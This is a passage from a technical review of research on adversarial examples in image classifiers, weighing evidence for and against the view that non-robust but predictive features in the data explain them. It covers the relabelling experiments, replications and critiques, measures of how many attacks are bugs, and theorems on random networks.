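If adversarial examples were only malfunctions, the new network should fail on real photographs. Attacks on the classifier with the corrupted weight, for example, would produce pictures of all kinds with a faint checkerboard and the label "ostrich". A network trained on them would learn that checkerboards mean ostrich, which wouldn't help it classify real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues argue more generally that if the first network is sensitive to a signal that doesn't predict the class of natural images, a network that learns from that signal won't predict the class either.

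Both new networks scored well above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. On the original test images, the network trained on the random version reached 63.3% accuracy and the one trained on the deterministic version reached 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the same two networks reached 55% and 44%, so they had not merely adapted to one heavily used test set.

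Ilyas and colleagues also used Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet categories into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Accuracy was 87.9% after training on the random version, 64.4% after training on the deterministic version and 96.6% after ordinary training. These figures are less impressive than they look because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories. Always answering "dog" would score 58% if every category has the same number of test images. Neither relabelled set would train a network to favour that answer, but the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

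### Why the deterministic version is the stronger test

In the random version, an attack may add a little of a robust feature to the image along with the non-robust ones. In the two-feature example, half of the images labeled $+1$ really belong to class $+1$, and the attack raises their average for A from 1 to 1.2. The other half come from class $-1$, and the attack raises their average from $-1$ to $-0.8$. The overall average is $+0.2$, so A now weakly predicts the new label, although no attack within the budget can reverse A. A network could learn this weak link and use it on ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Goh, who obtained a small amount of test accuracy this way.

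The deterministic version rules this out. With two classes, every image labeled $+1$ now comes from class $-1$. Feature A averages $-0.8$ in these images, so a network that relies on it will learn to associate negative values with class $+1$ and will misclassify ordinary images. The attack has moved B from $-0.1$ to $+0.1$, so only B has the same relationship to the label as in ordinary images. The best linear rule for these data has weights of $-0.8$ on A and 62.5 on B, and it classifies 98% of unaltered images correctly even though every label in its training set was wrong.

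A real network trained on the deterministic set can likewise fit the labels by learning the non-robust features of frogs or by learning to label dog shapes "frog". To measure how much it did each, Ilyas and colleagues compared its predictions on test images with the correct labels and with the shifted ones. The predictions matched the correct label on 43.7% of the images and the shifted label on 16.2%, so the network relied mainly, but not entirely, on non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD had added only faint features of the target class, the network would have relied mostly on the shapes.

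The pattern reversed when the deterministic set came from an adversarially trained network. Attacks within the budget seldom change such a network's answer, so the altered images contain little of the target class. The new network trained on these images gave the correct label for 5.8% of the test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. In the random version, the same change of source network lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 25.2%.

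Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random version on five sets of small medical images, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Averaged over classes, accuracy reached 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. They did not run the deterministic version, so traces of robust features may have contributed. Their results also suggest that relying on such features is risky even without an attacker. When they added blur, noise, compression and similar defects to the tissue images, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while an adversarially trained network reached 45.78%.

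### Why attacks transfer

If non-robust features are properties of the data, networks trained on different samples of it will tend to learn the same ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature for one network will then often reverse it for another. This would explain why attacks transferred between the two MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on non-overlapping sets of images.

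The explanation also implies that attacks built on ResNet-50 should more often fool architectures that are better at learning the non-robust features ResNet-50 uses. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the deterministic set from ResNet-50 and recorded their accuracy on the original test images. They then measured how often attacks on ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks with the same architectures. The attacks transferred more often to architectures that had scored higher on the test images. The relationship held even when they counted only cases in which the network gave the exact label the attacker wanted.

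Five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for some other reason. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) created perturbations designed not to transfer. New networks could not learn the classes from them, and Engstrom and colleagues report that this result fits the same trend line.

### A mismatch between two metrics

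Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case simple enough for exact mathematics, in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points:

$$y\in\{-1,+1\}\ \text{with equal chance},\qquad x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\Sigma_*)$$

The vector $\mu_*$ is the centre of class $+1$, and the matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes how far the points spread in each direction. The learner estimates both by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed points most probable. It labels a new point $x$ by the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. This is the rule from the two-feature example, with each mean divided by its variance.

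A classifier of this type measures the size of a change $\delta$ by the Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$, which for independent features measures each change in standard deviations. The attacker's L2 norm measures ordinary length. In the two-feature example, a change of 0.2 in either feature counts equally toward the attacker's L2 limit, but it is a fifth of a standard deviation in A and five standard deviations in B. B is vulnerable because a change to it can be small in the L2 norm but large in Mahalanobis distance.

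The first theorem puts a number on this disagreement. Suppose that the attacker has no fixed budget but pays a penalty for larger perturbations, at a rate $C$. The attack then raises the average loss by

$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I+(C\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\right)^2\right]-d=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^2-d$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, the $\sigma_i$ are the variances along the main axes of the cloud, and $C$ is large enough for every $C\sigma_i$ to exceed one. For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal, so that the two metrics agree up to scale. With $C=2$ and two variances of 1, for instance, the increase is 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same total, it is about 36. The class centres do not appear in the formula, which is about how well the fitted clouds describe the attacked points and not about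 how many points the classifier gets wrong.

A second theorem describes what a learner does if it trains against an attacker with a small L2 budget. It still finds the true centres, but it replaces the true spread with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_*+\tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. The learner acts as if every direction varied more than it does, and the exaggeration is proportionally greatest where the true variance is small. In the two-feature example, $\lambda=400$ corresponds to perturbations with a typical length of only about 0.03. The fitted variance of A hardly changes, but that of B more than triples, and the weight on B relative to A falls from 62.5 to about 18. Adversarial training in this model therefore mixes the attacker's metric into the one that the learner takes from the data. A third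 theorem states that, in the worst case over possible class centres, the robust classifier's gradient lies closer to the line between the two classes. This may help explain why gradients from adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

These theorems illustrate the idea but are weak evidence about photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that, on a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier can reach perfect standard accuracy even when an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed its training data, leaving almost all of it effectively mislabelled. Nothing like this happens with the photographs in CIFAR-10.

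### Which premises the results support

The relabelling experiments mainly support the premise that the data contain predictive features that small perturbations can reverse. Without such features, it is hard to explain how a network could learn to recognise real frogs from pictures of dogs labelled as frogs. Critics dispute whether the features belong to the photographs or to the networks that produced the perturbations.

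The experiments also show that attacks can work by reversing these features. The evidence comes from PGD attacks designed to make an ordinary network predict a chosen class, and it does not show how many of them work this way. A new network could still learn a good deal from a set in which half the perturbations carried information about the classes and the other half exploited useless flaws. The 43.7% is therefore not an estimate of the share of adversarial examples that come from useful features.

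There is less direct evidence that networks depend on these features when they classify ordinary images. The original network was clearly sensitive to them, since they changed its answers, and the network trained on the deterministic set relied on them more than on robust features. But neither result shows how many correct answers an ordinary network would lose without them. The robustified set doesn't settle this either. Training on it lowered standard accuracy by about ten points, but training on the control set, which kept the ordinary network's features, lowered it by nearly eight.

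The results from the robustified set fit well with the premise that ordinary training rewards only average accuracy, because the same training procedure produced a fairly robust network once the features that predicted the label were mainly robust. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training finds one that is accurate but not robust.

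In a footnote, Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran's perturbations as an example of vulnerability that has another cause. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they are purely a result of the dataset. Overfitting or high dimensionality may also cause them, and the architecture may determine which of the available features a network can learn. They do maintain that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as training leaves networks free to use non-robust features. This is narrower than the original paper's main claim that adversarial vulnerability is "a direct result" of sensitivity to features that generalise well, and the experiments support only the narrower version.

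## Whether non-robust features are real properties of the data

Other researchers repeated the relabelling experiments within three months. *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, invited comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues and published six with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reimplemented the experiments and found the same effect, although both were initially sceptical. Goh reproduced the random and deterministic versions with L2 attacks. Nakkiran reproduced the deterministic version with L2 and L-infinity attacks, and the effect survived many changes to his settings. He also found that networks trained on the original team's robustified images seemed fairly robust. No attempt at replication failed, so the dispute is about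 what the results mean.

### Leaked and contaminated features

In the random version, the attacks may have added faint robust features of the target class, and the new network may have learned from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy this could explain. He took the ten features, one per class, of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. Because these features are linear, he could prove that they remain useful under L2 perturbations of up to 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these ten features.

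On the random version, this classifier scored 23.5% on the original test images, where guessing gives 10%, so some robust features had leaked. Goh compares this with 88%, but that figure matches the original result on Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 network had reached 63.3%. He calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might leak more. On the deterministic version the classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, as expected if the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the measurement and replied that they had designed the deterministic version partly to deal with leakage.

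Goh's other comment concerns the loophole in the definition of non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considers linear features $f(x)=a^\top x/\|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$. Their usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\right]=\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

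The first term is the ordinary usefulness, and the second is the most an attacker can subtract. For an L2 budget, $\|a\|_*$ is the length of the weight vector; for an L-infinity budget, it is the sum of the absolute weights. The imaginary watermark classifier gives each of 1,000 pixel values a weight of 1/1000. The mark shifts their average up or down by 2, and the average has a standard deviation of about 2.1 across all the pictures, so the usefulness is $2/2.1\approx0.95$. A budget of 4 subtracts $4/2.1\approx1.90$, which leaves $-0.95$.

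The watermark is what Goh calls an ensemble, a collection of fragile features that each predict the label weakly but together predict it well. A contaminated feature, the kind the loophole allows, combines a robust predictor with something fragile and useless. Goh had to construct both kinds from CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs, because none of the basic directions of variation in those photographs seemed both useful and non-robust. Both kinds meet the definition, but only the ensemble supports the brittle-solution view, because an attacker can reverse the part of it that predicts the label.

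The deterministic experiment can tell them apart. In the earlier example, A is a robust predictor and N averages zero in both classes with a standard deviation of 0.01. After an attack that moves each by 0.2, the images labelled $+1$ average $-0.8$ on A and $+0.2$ on N. The best linear rule for these images has weights of $-0.8$ on A and $0.2/0.01^2=2{,}000$ on N. On ordinary images, N is only noise and the weight on A has the wrong sign, so the rule is right about 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues make the same argument in words. Since their real networks did much better than guessing, contamination can't be the main explanation. Goh agrees that the experiment distinguishes the two kinds, but points out that nobody has a concise definition that distinguishes them.

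### Learning from a network's mistakes

A network can also learn from wrong labels on unaltered images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He used it to relabel the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it mislabelled, with the wrong labels. A new network trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test images. Wallace then used a network trained on MNIST digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes with these labels reached 91.04% accuracy on the MNIST test digits.

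Wallace attributes all these results to distillation, in which a new network trained on an old network's outputs partly recovers the old network's features, even if the outputs are wrong. If he is right, the relabelled images contain information about the ResNet-50 that produced them, and perhaps not about photographs in general. In his simplest example, he placed 32 points at random in a square, gave them random labels, and trained a small network until it classified them all correctly. He then trained a second network only on adversarial examples made from those points, with the wrong labels that the first network gave them. The second network recovered the original labels of 23 points, where guessing would get about 16. Position had no real connection with label, so the second network had learned what the first had memorised.

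Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network must be learning the same features as the first, as they had hypothesised, because their results hold across architectures and so can't be explained by copied weights. They add that the new network would do badly on new photographs if those features didn't predict the label. In Wallace's CIFAR-10 experiment, the first network may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs and so labelled a horse in a field "frog". A new network would learn the same association, which often gives the right answer. They also cite Nakkiran, whose perturbed images agree with the first network's labels, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

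The reply works for photographs because the CIFAR-10 test images were new to both networks, so memorised labels would not help with them. Wallace, by contrast, tested his second small network on the same points that the first had memorised. Whatever the first CIFAR-10 network passed on must predict the labels of photographs it had never seen. But it could have passed on a robust feature, such as a green background, so learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of non-robust features. The evidence for those comes from the deterministic version of the experiment, where relying on the visible object would lead a network to the wrong class.

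### Fine detail in photographs

In a comment in the *Distill* discussion, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks regard non-robust features as one instance of a familiar problem, which is that models rely on superficial correlations in their data and fail when those correlations change. An attacker finds the worst such change. They cite an experiment in which a network learned from ImageNet photographs after an extreme filter had removed everything but the finest detail. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, yet the network chose the right label out of 1,000 for half of them.

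This experiment is the more direct evidence that the data contain such features, because neither an attack nor an earlier network produced the signal, so Wallace's objection doesn't apply. The experiment did not measure how small a perturbation would reverse the signal, but a pattern too faint for people to see is presumably faint enough for a small perturbation to overwrite.

Gilmer and Hendrycks doubt that adversarial training removes the underlying problem. It makes networks less sensitive to changes in fine detail but lowered accuracy on images with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. They think it makes networks rely on different superficial regularities. Engstrom and colleagues agree that small perturbations are only a small part of what networks should withstand. They add that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a flaw that would disappear as models improved, and had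 not connected it with useful features.

### Fragments of meaningful patterns

Although adversarial perturbations look like noise, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such a feature would be present whenever the robust pattern is, whereas an artifact of data collection would be independent of that pattern.

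To test this, they trained a network on the deterministic version of CIFAR-10, so that it learned non-robust features and associated robust features with the wrong labels. They then tested it on images filtered through adversarially trained networks, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were independent, the network should score below the 10% expected from guessing. It scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, depending on the filter's training budget. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, where guessing gives 11.1%. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, and the test assumes that filtering removes every non-robust signal that is not part of a robust pattern. The results suggest that some non-robust features are fragments of robust patterns, but they don't show that most are.

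The same study has better evidence that trained networks use non-robust features. Springer and colleagues also filtered the test images through an ordinary network. The filtered images still look much like the random photographs the procedure starts from. A separately trained ordinary network gave 58.3% of them the label of the original test image, while an adversarially trained network did so for only 9.93%. The ordinary network had learned to respond to these features from normal images alone. The contrast was much weaker on the nine-class ImageNet set, at 51.9% and 44.1%. The figures also don't measure how many correct answers on unaltered photographs depend on these features.

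Networks share some non-robust features more than others. The ordinary network scored 79.9% on images filtered through a network trained against attacks with a tiny L2 budget of 1/16, better than on images filtered through an ordinary network. Targeted attacks built on such slightly robust networks also transferred far more often than attacks built on ordinary ones. Springer and colleagues infer that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones. But part of the difference in accuracy may arise simply because images filtered through an ordinary network keep more of the random photograph, which is evidence for another class.

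### Features that help only one kind of training

All these networks learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels (self-supervised learning). They tried three such methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representations to see how well these predicted the labels.

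They built robust and non-robust training sets by filtering images through adversarially trained and ordinary supervised networks. They then divided the accuracy obtained from each set by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* gives these ratios for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes:

| Training set | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
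|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

Non-robust features from self-supervised networks also worked best with the method that produced them. On CIFAR-10, features from a contrastive network gave 60.02% accuracy when another contrastive network learned from them, but 18.71% with supervised learning, 13.66% with diffusion and 10.09% with masked-image training. Features from the masked-image network had only a tiny advantage with their own method, giving 22.19% compared with 21.65% for contrastive learning. Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts"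 and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images to make a network associate it with a label.

The comparison between the two sets is not entirely fair, because their images were made under different limits. The robust images could change without limit, so they came to resemble their labels. The non-robust images started as random photographs and could change by at most 0.5 in the L2 norm, so the visible object had nothing to do with the label. A self-supervised network learns its representations without labels. If its task is to fill in a missing patch, the visible object helps a great deal, while a faint perturbation hardly helps. The low ratios may therefore mean only that these methods did little to make the networks represent the perturbation, even though it predicts the label.

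Even if the ratios are accurate, they do not refute the brittle-solution view. Its second premise requires features that predict the label on ordinary data, and Li and colleagues confirm that supervised networks can learn them. A shortcut that works for one training objective but fails under attack is still a brittle solution. The backdoor comparison also fits this view, since a planted pattern does predict the label in the images that contain it. The study does count against the stronger claim that non-robust features are properties of the data that any good learner would find. It also weakens the recurrence test, since sibling networks may make the same error only because they share a training objective.

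Li and colleagues also question whether robust features are enough to make a network robust. In the conference version, a network trained on a robustified CIFAR-10 set had only 3.65% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues had measured 21.85% with PGD, and Li and colleagues suggested that the weakness of PGD might explain that result. In a revised version their own figure is 18.93%, which is close to the original, so this criticism is now much less convincing. However, the self-supervised networks gained almost nothing from robustified images, with robust accuracies below 3% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, so the data alone do not determine robustness.

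### Artefacts that carry information

Buckner's idea of processing artefacts fits features that predict the label but depend on how a network learns. His main example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding sine waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, even though it is not in the signal itself. It could help someone measure the rhythm of a heartbeat, but relying on it for the exact voltage when setting a pacemaker could be a serious mistake.

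The brittle-solution argument would hold even if non-robust features were predictive artefacts, because the network would still get right answers from them and an attacker could still exploit them. Buckner asks whether scientists should rely on such features, and he thinks they cannot know until they understand where the features come from. He allows that some features people fail to see may be real. Many animals, for example, have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most humans miss.

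Buckner recommends triangulation to separate artefacts from patterns in the data. Researchers apply very different methods to the same data and check whether the same feature appears each time. Li and colleagues in effect did this, and their results suggest that many non-robust features depend on the method. Buckner warns, however, that researchers must know which design choices produce which features before they can tell what to vary. Li and colleagues used the same architecture for supervised and contrastive learning, so a difference in architecture cannot explain the low contrastive ratios. The masked-image and diffusion networks differed from the supervised one in both architecture and training objective, so either difference could explain their ratios.

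## Adversarial examples that use no predictive feature

The fourth premise of the brittle-solution argument is that successful attacks work by reversing features that predict the label. Nakkiran found a way to produce many attacks that succeed without reversing such features, so the premise is not true of every attack. It is harder to say how many ordinary attacks are like his.

### Attacks that fool only one network

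Nakkiran suspected that PGD mixes two things. An attacker who wants a network to label a dog "aeroplane" may find that the gradient makes the picture slightly bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. This part of the perturbation carries information about aeroplanes, while the rest may only exploit quirks of one network. To isolate the quirks, he trained ten more networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, and had the attack minimise

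$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

The first term is small when the attacked network $f$ gives the target label $t$, and the sum is small when the ten other networks still give the correct label $y$. Making the picture bluer would push all eleven networks towards "aeroplane", which would increase the sum.

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on a new network that the attack had not used. The new network classified 52.1% of the ordinary PGD images as the target label, but only 0.8% of the images from his attack. With an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the usual one, these figures were 82.5% and 1.7%.

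He also repeated the deterministic relabelling experiment, in which every dog image is labelled "frog", for example. A network trained on his images gave the correct label for only 2.5% of unaltered test images and the shifted label for 75.9%. It had learned to match the visible objects to the shifted labels, because it learned nothing about the classes from the perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that this supports their view, since new networks also stopped learning from the perturbations once they no longer transferred. That is a fair argument about why attacks transfer, but it doesn't show that the fourth premise holds in general. When Nakkiran ran the relabelling experiment with ordinary PGD, his results were more mixed than those of Ilyas and colleagues. With L2 attacks, his new network gave the correct label more often than the shifted one (33.2% against 27.3%), but with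 L-infinity attacks it gave the correct label less often (23.7% against 40.4%).

### A problem with no fragile features

Nakkiran also built a classification problem in which, he argues, the data have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. He doesn't use Ilyas and colleagues' definition, because he thinks every dataset has non-robust features under it. Each of his images is entirely white or entirely black, with pixel values of $+1$ or $-1$ plus random noise of up to 0.1, and has a 10% chance of a wrong label. A classifier that checks whether the average pixel is positive errs only on the mislabeled images, even if an attacker shifts every pixel by almost 0.9.

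He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. To fit a white image labelled "black", the network must distinguish it from nearly identical white images by pixel noise alone, so its output has to change steeply over tiny distances. A network he trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

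This vulnerability is a malfunction on the removal test, because the sensitivity to noise did not improve accuracy on new images. But it needs both the pixel noise and the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues note that ordinary networks stay robust on this problem without label noise or overfitting. This example is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens with photographs.

### Measuring how many attacks are bugs

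Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many successful PGD attacks are adversarial bugs, meaning adversarial examples that work without adding or removing any predictive feature of the data. They averaged the outputs of the attacked network's four siblings into one list of probabilities, $\tilde f(x)$, and measured how much the attack changed this average:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{src}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{y_{\mathrm{src}},\,y_{\mathrm{adv}}}}$$

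$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and largest when they have no label in common. The attack turns the image $x_{\mathrm{src}}$ with label $y_{\mathrm{src}}$ into $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$, which the attacked network labels $y_{\mathrm{adv}}$. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between the siblings' outputs for two unaltered images, one from each of those classes. If a dog image becomes a "frog" with a score near 1, the siblings' outputs change about as much as they differ between an ordinary dog and an ordinary frog, so the attack probably changed features the siblings share. A score near 0 means that their outputs barely changed.

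Requiring a low score is a strict test because an attack can raise the score without fooling any sibling. Suppose there are two classes and the siblings give ordinary images their correct label with 99% confidence. If an attack lowers this confidence to 90%, the score is about 0.19.

Crawford and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. They repeated Nakkiran's relabelling test and got 7.8% accuracy from non-transferring images, compared with 33.4% from ordinary PGD images. They also tested whether attacks still worked after the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training, since a network trained this way should rely on features that these changes preserve. After the changes, the network still gave the target label to 95.1% of ordinary attacked images, but to only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones. It assigned 85.7% of the non-transferring images to their original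 class.

The second check has a weakness. The non-transferring attack has to fool its target without fooling the siblings, so its images may end up closer to the border between classes, where any disturbance could stop them from fooling the target. Both attacks also used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, which favours ordinary PGD.

For CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues report these percentages of successful attacks with a score below 0.10:

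| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training | Ordinary training on robustified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported | 40.3% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% | 30.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% | 9.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% | not reported |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% | not reported |

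For an ordinary network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs, but almost none are at the usual budget of 8/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits, the share of successful attacks on an ordinary network that were bugs fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than attacks that change features, and that gradient attacks tend to change features once the budget is large enough.

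The bugs still exist at larger budgets, since every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 8/255. At 8/255, Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples for nearly every image, while ordinary PGD produced almost no low scores. The fourth premise therefore holds for most ordinary PGD attacks at the usual budget, but fails for many weaker attacks and for attacks designed to avoid shared features.

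Even at 8/255, the 0.2% figure probably exaggerates how cleanly attacks use features. At that budget, nearly half of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD images failed to make a new network predict the target label. His networks were smaller and his attack was shorter, but many attacks may fall in between, shifting the sibling networks' outputs without fooling them.

The measure assumes that siblings share real features but not flaws. Crawford and colleagues cite evidence that convolutional networks (the usual kind for images, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture) learn similar decision boundaries from different random starts. They warn that the assumption may fail where training runs vary a lot. A predictive feature that only one network had learned would then count as a bug. The measure might also count useless sensitivities as features if several networks trained on the same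 mislabelled black and white squares developed similar ones.

### Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation

Adversarial training protects against bugs as well as making features harder to reverse. Bugs account for 36.6% of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at 8/255, but far fewer attacks succeed than against the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 61.6%, so bugs caused new errors on only about 10% of all test images. For the ordinary network, the same calculation gives about 18% at 1/255 and 36% at 3/255. Adversarial training also raised the average L-infinity perturbation needed to change shared features from 0.013 (about 3/255) to 0.051 (13/255).

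Sharpness-aware minimisation affects mainly the bugs. It resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights $w$ instead of the image:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|v\|<r}L(w+v,x,y)\right]$$

Training therefore favours weights whose loss stays low when they all shift slightly, by a total distance of less than $r$. Crawford and colleagues tried this training method because, in the examples they plotted, the loss for the target label had such a sharp minimum around a bug that a small random change to the image was enough to leave it. Around feature-based adversarial examples, the loss was about as smooth as around ordinary photographs.

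On CIFAR-10, the method cut the share of bugs by more than half at 1/255 and 3/255. On SVHN at 3/255, it cut the share from 34.7% to 0.2%. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255, but only from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255, and not at all at 5/255. The perturbation needed to change shared features stayed at 0.013, which counts against other researchers' suggestion that the method makes networks robust by teaching them more robust features.

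Those researchers had also found that the method did not lower accuracy on unaltered images. Under the removal test, this is expected if the sensitivities the method removes serve no purpose. But the lower share may have another cause. The siblings were also trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which may make networks more alike and so give them more flaws in common.

### Why robustified images do not make networks fully robust

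Crawford and colleagues trained a network on robustified images, and it kept 2.0% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks at this budget seem to use features that the siblings share, since only 9.6% scored below 0.10. This is evidence against the explanation that the gap comes from bugs, which could remain if the images removed non-robust features but gave no protection against accidental flaws.

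Crawford and colleagues used the network as a filter to make another set of images, to see what it had learned. The new images looked much like those made with an ordinary network as the filter, and not like the original robustified images. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had gone back to non-robust features. Robust features may contain non-robust ones, as Springer and colleagues had argued, and ordinary training can pick out the non-robust ones.

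This answers the suggestion by Li and colleagues that robust features are not enough for robustness, since the network may never have relied on those features. The evidence is not conclusive, because Crawford and colleagues judged the new images by eye. The sibling networks also trained on the same filtered images, so they could share a flaw that the filter introduced.

### Networks that have learned nothing

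Before training, a network has random weights, so no learned feature can explain its behaviour. Its labels are arbitrary, and an adversarial example is a small change to the input that reverses its answer. A random linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x$ shows why such changes exist. The input has $d$ numbers and length $\sqrt d$, and the weights are independent with variance $1/d$. The output is typically about 1 in size, and the gradient, which is $w$, also has a length of about 1. A step of length about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that moves the output towards zero, is enough to change the output's sign. This step is a fraction $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length, or less than 2% for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

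Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the same scale applies to some random networks with several layers. Their networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input $x$ and large input dimension $d$, following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, almost always reverses the network's answer. Unlike general arguments from high-dimensional geometry, this result doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed, so it holds even where some other classifier would be robust.

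The condition on width turned out to be unnecessary. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, allow layers of very different widths, as long as none is extremely narrow compared with the widest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a single step $s$ along the gradient reverses the answer, where

$$\frac{\|s\|}{\|x\|}\le C^{\ell}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

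Here $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers and $C$ is a constant. The proof works because these networks are almost linear near any given input. It requires a fixed depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that some limit on depth is needed, because sufficiently deep random networks give nearly the same output for every input and so have no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the remaining limit on width and extended the result to many other activation functions.

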